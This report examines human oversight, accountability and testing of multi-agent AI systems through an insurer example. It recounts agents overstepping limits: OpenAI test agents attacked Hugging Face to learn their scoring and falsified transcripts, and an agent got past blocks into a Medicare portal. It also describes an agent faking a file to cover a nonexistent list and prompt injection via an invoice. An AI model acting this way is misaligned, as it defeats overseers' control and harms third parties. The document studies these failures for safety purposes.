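None of these experiments asked one person to supervise a whole group of interacting agents, which is probably harder. Older research on automation gives some reason to expect problems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarizes this research as showing that more automation improves routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and less able to recover when the automation fails.

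### How approval habits change with experience

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the number of comments per review fell by 22%.

Approval rates may have risen because the agents improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less, which suggests they were reading less carefully, although reviewers with good reason to trust an agent might also comment less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) used the same data to build a classifier that detects habituation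 from reviewers' comments. Its F1 score was 0.74, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. A company might use a similar classifier as an early warning, but it would need testing in the workplace first.

In the survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence in such surveys, so the last figure is probably too low.

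Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence about experienced users. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. It advises against requiring human approval for every action and recommends focusing on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene.

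This interpretation is plausible, but interruptions are weak evidence of good oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions users caught. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and treats the figures as upper bounds. The evidence comes mainly from software, where a test can expose a mistake within minutes, while a claims officer has no comparable test for a claim that the agent wrongly refused.

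At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated checking the default for new sessions on several plans. If experienced users learned when to interrupt by first approving actions one at a time, new users may now not get that practice.

### Remedies for overloaded reviewers

Reid and colleagues recommend all the measures below. Applied to the insurer, they might look like this:

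| Remedy | What the insurer would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Ask people only about large, unusual or irreversible actions | Nobody checks an error that lands in the wrong tier |
| Limits on reviewer load | Pause low-priority agents or add reviewers when the queue gets too long | Customers wait, especially after a storm |
| Planted errors | Put a few invented claims with known mistakes in the queue | Reviewers lose time, and software must block the fake payments |
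| Authority to pause or roll back | Hold payments for an hour, and let an officer cancel them or stop the agents | Every correct payment arrives an hour later |
| Readable handoff summaries | Show which agent passed what to which other agent, and why | A neat summary can hide a mistake |

Researchers have tested risk tiers more than the other remedies. One version is Anthropic's classifier, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

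People may still approve overreaching actions when a system refers those actions to them. For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model handled some actions automatically and referred ten to participants, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They received fewer requests than the group asked to approve every action, but blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them.

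Tiers based on amounts would also miss small wrong payments such as the storm claim. The insurer could have people check a random sample of small payments, but this uses up some of the time the tiers saved.

Planted errors work as a measurement, since the experiments by Anthropic and by Dissanayake and colleagues depended on them. It is less clear that planting errors regularly makes reviewers more vigilant. Dissanayake's participants caught 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, but practice could explain the improvement. The method is better suited to assessing a whole team, because the insurer would need a lot of fake claims to assess anyone individually. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

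Limits on reviewer load are only a recommendation so far. The drop in attention during Anthropic's sessions is a reason to have a limit, but the insurer can't determine from it what the limit should be. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many planted errors they catch. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that reviewers keep their skills. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and having someone check long runs of approvals, but they tested neither idea.

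Giving people the authority to pause agents or roll back their actions is also mostly a recommendation. Developers already interrupt their agents, but the studies above did not measure how much harm this prevents. When several agents are involved in a payment, rolling it back requires someone to cancel the payment, correct the letter to the customer, and correct any record that another agent has since relied on.

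The closest test of readable summaries had discouraging results. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether an agent's answers were correct. Each person used both an ordinary log of the agent's steps and a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People found errors faster with the new display, but they judged answers correctly 77% of the time with it and 73% with the log, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the log.

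One likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display put a green tick next to it. A summary based on the intake agent's record would repeat the wrong storm date in the same way. Showing the customer's own words beside the recorded date might avoid this, but it would give the officer more to read.

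## Tracing a failure and answering for it

When someone notices the insurer's wrong $4,000 payment for the storm that the intake agent misdated, there are three things to settle:

- Causal attribution is working out which step caused the harm. Here it points to the intake agent's misreading of the date.
- Accountability is the duty to explain what happened and put it right. The head of claims may have this duty even though she never saw the claim.
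- Liability is the legal duty to pay for the harm. Here the insurer simply bears the loss, unless a contract lets it recover the money from a vendor.

The insurer can often settle one of these without the others. If its agents wrongly refuse a claim, it can apologise and pay the customer the same day without knowing which agent failed. To prevent another wrong refusal, though, it needs to know which agent failed.

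### Which step caused the harm?

Roughly, a step caused the harm if a correct action at that point would have prevented it. Engineers can test this by correcting the step and rerunning everything after it many times, because the results vary, with the payment tool disconnected. If the pipeline approves the payment in 18 of 20 runs with the wrong date and in 1 of 20 runs with the right one, the estimated effect of the wrong date is 18/20 − 1/20 = 0.85, which is strong evidence that the misreading caused the payment.

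This works well for the storm claim, but attribution can fail in at least three ways.

The record may be incomplete. If the insurer kept the intake agent's summary and deleted the customer's message, nobody can tell whether the agent misread the date or the customer mistyped it. If a customer's personal agent wrote the message, part of the record belongs to someone else, and organisations need shared rules for joining their logs.

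Even a complete record may not show a single decisive step. Suppose the assessment agent also had the customer's message and had been instructed to check the date whenever a policy had recently lapsed. A correct action by either agent would have prevented the payment. Engineers can blame the earlier error, but this is only a convention. The later error may be more useful to fix, since a working check would also catch other agents' mistakes.

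Harm can also come from a series of reasonable steps. Suppose the insurer promises a decision within 30 days. The intake agent waits 10 days for photographs, the triage agent leaves a non-urgent claim in the queue for 9, and the assessment agent waits 14 for a second repair quote. Each wait is within that agent's limit, but together they take 33 days. Meanwhile, rain comes through the damaged roof and ruins a ceiling. Shortening any of the waits by three days would have kept the promise, so the test identifies every agent as a cause, though none made an error. It is more useful to explain the failure by the lack of a limit for the whole claim.

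### How accurately can software find the faulty step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to identify both from the logs. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

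Later methods did better on the same logs. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng et al., 2025) had the model work out what would have happened if a suspected step had gone differently. This method identified the step that caused the failure in 47.5% of cases from automatically generated systems and 29.3% from hand-built ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so today's figures are probably higher.

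Real failures can also be harder to trace than those in the benchmark. Its tasks have known correct answers and its logs are complete, while an insurer may have neither. The experts had to name one decisive step for each failure, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well software handles a failure with no single decisive step, like the delayed claim. Software with this level of accuracy could give an engineer a shortlist of steps to rerun, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which vendor has to pay.

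### What a usable log contains

Many organisations keep logs that are no help when they need them. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, describes advice to US federal agencies that centres on whether they can actually use their logs when an attack hits. The same test works for the storm claim. To reconstruct it, the insurer would need roughly the following:

| What to record | What it would settle |
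|---|---|
| One case number on every step, with the time | Which of the day's thousands of actions belong to this claim |
| The agent instance, and the versions of its model and instructions | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour, and what to rerun |
| The exact input, including the customer's message | Whether the customer or the intake agent got the date wrong |
| What each agent sent, and what the next one received | Whether something went missing in the handoff |
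| Every tool call and its result, including blocked calls | Whether the policy database returned the right dates |
| Who delegated the task, and with what authority | Whether the agent was entitled to make the payment |
| What a human reviewer saw and decided | Whether the reviewer could have noticed the error |

The insurer should also keep the agents' written reasoning, as a clue rather than proof, and store the whole log where no agent can change it.

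A log this full contains a lot of private information, and an insurer that handles medical claims would be creating a second copy of its most sensitive data. It could restrict who reads the log and delete entries after a fixed period, but if that period is three months and a customer appeals after five, the evidence will be gone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, shows how hard it becomes to attribute a failure when many agents are involved. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.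 About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face said that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

One agent did much of the coordinating. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. It is an obvious agent to blame, but the other 21 had received no such work, and another agent might have taken over the coordination in its absence. There were also causes outside the agents. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the infrastructure allowed supposedly isolated agents to communicate.

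The record was unusually rich but had gaps. METR's datasets missed a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the agents themselves had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. The investigators had around 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

METR's independence also had limits. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free access to OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that in some judgement calls it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. METR's report is probably the best public account of how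 the agents behaved, but it does not examine OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its case does not depend on showing that a particular agent was at fault. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later, and misled the public about its safeguards. The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI has said it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring.

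The state is suing OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. It wants court orders, repayment of any improper gains, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it named. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI has acknowledged, the penalty would be about $200,000 per entity. That is trivial for OpenAI, so an order to change how it tests its agents would matter much more. Counting each person who received a misleading statement could produce a far larger sum.

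### Does a multi-agent system leave no one responsible?

Some people argue that systems like these create a responsibility gap, because it is fair to hold someone responsible only for what they controlled and could have foreseen. The model's developer did not know about the insurer's pipeline, the engineer who set up the intake agent did not control the assessment agent, and the head of claims never saw the payment. The agents can't answer for anything in a meaningful sense. If the harm came from how the parts interacted, then on this view nobody is responsible, because nobody controlled or foresaw it.

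This seems right about blame for a particular act, but somebody can still be accountable. Organisations can assign accountability to a role before anything goes wrong, since the general kind of failure may be easy to foresee even when the particular failure is impossible to predict. A ship's captain answers for a collision that happened while she was asleep, because somebody has to make sure that the ship has a competent watch. Similarly, the head of claims could answer for whether the pipeline has an overall time limit, regardless of who caused the latest delay.

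In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discounted fare. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed. The case involved one chatbot on the airline's own website, so it was much easier to decide than a dispute between several companies' agents would be.

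Assigning roles in advance can also produce a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure in an automated system can fall on a human who had little control over it. Unless the head of claims has the power to stop the agents, a log she can use, and enough staff to read it, making her responsible mostly shields her superiors from blame.

The reply is weakest when no single organisation has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk they discuss, but accept that some risks fall to no existing actor. An insurer can name someone to answer for its decision to accept claims from unknown agents, but not for how those agents behave as a group.

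### What EU law asks of deployers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems largely by what they are for, so two insurers running the same agent can have different duties. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" uses, most of which the Act lists.

| What the insurer uses an agent for | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Assessing storm damage claims on home policies | Not on the high-risk list, but customers must know that they are dealing with AI |
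| Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' health insurance | High-risk, and the deployer must also assess the effects on fundamental rights |
| Screening job applicants | High-risk |
| Writing internal software | Generally neither |

Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor how the system works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, tell employees before using the system at work, and tell people when the system makes or helps make certain decisions about them. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The fine for breaking these rules can reach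 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the harmonised standards were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI still applies from August 2026. It falls on the provider, which includes an insurer that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name.

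An insurer can also take on a provider's much heavier duties by changing an agent's purpose. If it buys a general document agent and starts using it to set health insurance prices, the insurer counts as the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Links between agents make this harder to notice. If the pricing agent starts reading notes that the claims agent leaves in a shared database, the claims agent has arguably become part of a high-risk system without anyone at the insurer deciding that it should.

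Conversely, a high-risk system can look harmless when someone examines its agents one at a time. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data, which is more or less the intake agent's job. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, but the Act doesn't say whether linked agents count as one system or several. The answer could determine whether the intake agent in a health insurance pipeline is exempt.

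*AI Agents Under EU Law*, an April working paper by Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), addresses several of these problems. Some of the group work on the European standards committee JTC 21, but the paper is not the committee's official position. They tell providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because the external actions determine which laws apply. An agent that only summarises documents triggers few laws, while one that screens applicants or handles personal data triggers several.

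The paper's strongest conclusion is that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This seems right, because a provider that can't say how a system has changed can't show that it still matches its assessment. The conclusion also makes the version records in the log more important. The advice to make an inventory is for providers, but an insurer could do the same for its claims pipeline, including every handoff.

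None of these duties directly compensates a customer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer can be liable without fault for injury, damage to private property or loss of data. If a company fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court can presume that the product was defective, so a company with missing logs could lose its case. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as the money a customer loses when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim. The customer would normally rely on the insurance contract to recover that money.

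### Ten practices for control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), voluntary advice from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

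The definition separates control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the harm, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. The harm in a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies mention unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

Many of the insurer's likely failures would fall outside the definition:

- The intake agent misreads the storm date. This is a mistake, but it does not compromise a control.
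- The assessment agent obeys an instruction hidden in a repair invoice. The agencies treat this as an instructed action, because an attacker directed it.
- Several agents stay within their limits and together delay a claim. No agent has compromised anything.
- The assessment agent finds an old administrator's password and uses it to pay claims above its limit. This is a control incident. If the software had blocked the attempt, it would probably be a near-miss.

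A deployer that recorded only control incidents would therefore miss most of the everyday errors that cost its customers money, so it has reason to keep a wider incident list. The agencies' narrower focus is understandable, because they did not write mainly for deployers. They say only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers whose agents are highly capable and work on long tasks with little supervision.

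| Stage | The ten practices | How the insurer might use them |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; organisational readiness | Limit access, rehearse a shutdown, and give outsiders a way to report problems |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; validate and secure the monitors | Watch for unusual payments, and test whether the alerts work |
| Respond | Collect and analyse evidence; mitigate and shut down | Save the logs, then withdraw the agents' credentials |
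| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Fix the weakness before any agent pays another claim |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share publicly | Tell the customers and the vendor, and check which authorities need to know |

Some of the agencies' advice suits a developer better than an insurer. They recommend paying particular attention to ways an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but an insurer that rents its model usually can't access the weights. Other advice, such as limiting communication between agents to intended channels, is easy to transfer. The agencies largely leave a scheme for scoring an incident's severity to future work, so two insurers could rate the same event quite differently.

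Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also caution against relying solely on AI to monitor other AI, and want executives involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. METR's president had told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read. An insurer with three agents has far less data, so people could check a useful share of it.

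### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows how long news of an incident can take to reach the people affected. In June 2026, OpenAI's researchers asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other routes and gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to a server. The government had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information.

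Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review and had recorded it by the later date |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not yet told the agency that runs the portal |
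| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat in an inbox that the agency checked once a day |
| 11 to 19 September | About 8 days | The agency confirmed the weakness, and the news reached the prime minister's office |

The government announced the breach on 24 September, more than three months after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. The prime minister criticised the company for writing to a public mailbox meant for security tips. The mailbox was a sensible place to report a weakness in a website, but not to tell a government that the company's own agent had broken in. The email's subject was a "security vulnerability".

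Monitoring would have addressed the first delay, and a notification deadline the second. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident does not shorten the weeks before the company notices it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes a security researcher who argues that if a well-resourced AI lab can't see such behaviour in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. This warning is reasonable, although OpenAI was searching billions of runs and an ordinary deployer has far fewer.

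An insurer could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent got into a repair company's private records while checking an invoice, the insurer's staff would need to know whom to call, and an email to a general enquiries address would probably not be enough. The repair company would also need someone who could recognise that the message was urgent.

### How organisations report and share incidents

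NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing, which people often combine. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and others to learn from one another and prevent harm. A regulator needs an incident report to act on the Medicare breach, while other companies need shared information to avoid repeating it.

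Failure tracing and accountability both remain patchy. California says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Some of the others may have been minor, but outsiders can't check that, and companies that choose which incidents to publish also shape what others learn. California also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

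Australia is moving towards compulsory reporting of AI incidents. The government accepted a recommendation to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Such reporting would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstates this as a mandate. The government is also weighing an offence of failing to prevent such incidents, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

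Signatories of the international Paris Call for AI Safety and Security promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November, according to The Next Web (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Call sets no deadlines, so a signatory could wait 83 days to alert someone, as OpenAI did with Medicare, without clearly breaking it. It may still help if the companies build working channels between their security teams, but those channels would mostly connect developers and governments, and an insurer would not automatically hear about a problem in the model it rents.

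An alert that only describes what happened also has limited use. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to determine which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. A deployer could also work in two stages, warning affected customers within a day or two and sending the vendor a fuller account once engineers have rerun the suspected steps.

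Penalties make this harder, because if every reported incident can become evidence in a lawsuit, a company has a reason to look less carefully or to describe a break-in as a vulnerability. But if reports never have consequences, a company has little reason to prevent the next incident. One compromise is to punish late or missing reports more heavily than prompt ones and to accept reports of near-misses in confidence. The insurer could do the same internally, since a claims officer who expects blame for a bad handoff may correct the record without reporting the mistake.

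For now, a deployer often has no obvious place to report a failure between agents. The vendor may want to know about a fault in its model but have little interest in a date lost between two of the insurer's own agents. NIST has not yet clarified each party's obligations, so contracts have to settle most of them. The insurer could require its vendor to report incidents in the underlying model within a fixed number of days, and agree in return to supply the logs the vendor needs to investigate.

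## Whether agents tested one by one are safe together

Before the insurer puts its claims pipeline to work, it has to judge whether the agents are safe enough. The easiest way is to test them one at a time. Engineers give the intake agent a few hundred old claims, check the records it writes, and do the same for the triage and assessment agents. If all three pass, the insurer switches the pipeline on. That decision relies on an inference:

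1. Each agent passes its own test.
2. The test conditions match the conditions of use.
3. The agents' errors are independent of one another.
4. Later agents catch earlier agents' mistakes.
5. So the agents are safe together.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if all four premises are true. The assessment and complaints agents that together pay the same customer twice could both have perfect test scores, because neither makes an error. The premises are also doubtful.

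### What a 95% score becomes in a chain

An agent always passes its test at some rate. Suppose a pipeline has five stages, each stage is right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five stages are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

So nearly one claim in four goes wrong, even though every agent scored 95%. Each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time for the whole pipeline to reach 95%.

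If a pipeline of five agents, each correct 95% of the time, caught and fixed half of all errors, it would succeed about 88% of the time. Without any fixes, it would succeed 95% of the time if the agents always failed on the same claims, because fewer claims would contain an error. Shared errors are therefore fairly harmless in a chain, but they do a lot of damage when agents vote.

The assessment agent scored 95% on the test. If the engineers gave it only correct records, that score doesn't measure how it handles incorrect ones.

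### The same agent, alone and in a team

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared how the same models handled a task alone and in a team. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it among eight coding agents. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose what to give up. The researchers ran most set-ups about 30 times.

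With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the software built by a team of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the software built by a single agent, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for the other two models. In another task, the agents built a news recommender and had to keep misinformation out of its recommendations. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a good score for a single agent doesn't show how a team of such agents will do, and neither does a good team score on a different task.

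Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coding agent kept to its own part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but explained the recommender results much less well.

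Neither a group chat nor having the agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent authorized to change any part of the software. All the models came from one company. Both tasks also forced the agents to trade safety against another goal, so the gap could be smaller in tasks without that conflict.

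Agents can also do worse together because they serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built 77 scenarios in which several users wanted a share of a limited resource, such as a computing budget or clinic appointments. They compared teams that had one agent per user with a single coordinator that acted for everyone. They chose requests that current models could handle individually, so that any gap between the two would reflect coordination rather than ability.

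In the computing scenarios, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams also left more agents idle. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

In another set of scenarios, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a particular request. The agent placing the order was sent that request in at least 94% of completed episodes, but had it in context before the order went through in only 47 to 67%. A test of a single agent would be unlikely to include a message from another agent that arrives too late.

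More communication did not always help. In the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5% of the time when they could message one another and 81.0% of the time when they could only share patient notes. Most of these results measure how well the group served its users rather than how much harm it did. But the coordinator also did better in nine scenarios with a safety-related request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

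*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that individual tests can miss a group failure. Agents worked in groups of nine, and their requests for shared resources determined how many of eight jobs got done. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. The two conditions used the same prompts overall and differed only in how those prompts were distributed among the groups.

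With one model, the agents requested option A almost equally often in the two conditions (160 and 158 times out of 216). But groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 for groups with the same number. A second model showed a similar gap, while a third behaved the same in every condition. Testing agents individually could not have revealed the gap, because each prompt appeared in both conditions.

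### Three checkers that share a mistake

A natural response to unreliable agents is to have several check the same thing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), for example, proposes using redundancy and consensus to make systems reliable, rather than improving each agent.

Suppose three agents check a claim, each is wrong 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is the chance that exactly two are wrong plus the chance that all three are:

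3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three checkers each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if they always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra checkers add cost without reducing errors.

Real models fall in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In a dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. In a second dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so this problem may get worse as models improve.

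These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often two models fail together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine AI judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes:

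effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models estimating quantities. At that level, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent answers.

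Using another company's model as a checker would therefore help the insurer, but probably less than it expects. Ordinary software that compares the storm date on a claim with weather records would not misread the customer's message the way a second language model might.

### Do later agents catch earlier mistakes?

Later agents in a chain catch some of the errors that earlier agents make. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested a chain of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions, using eight combinations of three models. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Across all 5,384 runs, the planner was wrong 901 times and the final answer was wrong about 690 times. The executor and critic therefore reduced the number of wrong answers by less than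 a quarter, counting the right answers they changed to wrong ones.

The models are old, and current ones may correct more errors. But Barrak's later agents could see the original question, an advantage that many real agents lack. If the insurer's assessment agent sees only the intake agent's record, it has little chance of noticing a misread date.

Checkers can also look at the wrong things. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,642 records of multi-agent systems at work and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. About 24% of the failures involved weak checking or stopping too early. Many checkers checked only superficially even when told to be thorough. One chess program passed because its code compiled, though nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the overall goal raised one system's task success by 15.6%.

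Another 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as agents repeating steps or not recognising that the task was finished. The remaining 32% arose between agents, for example when one guessed instead of asking. That share may be too high, because its largest part, 13% of all failures, consists of cases where an agent's actions did not match its own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without these cases, the share would be about 19%.

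A later agent can even make an earlier mistake harder to find. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, a Claude agent created an empty file with the list's name instead of pointing out that there was no list. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Over four days, the four agents searched for more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

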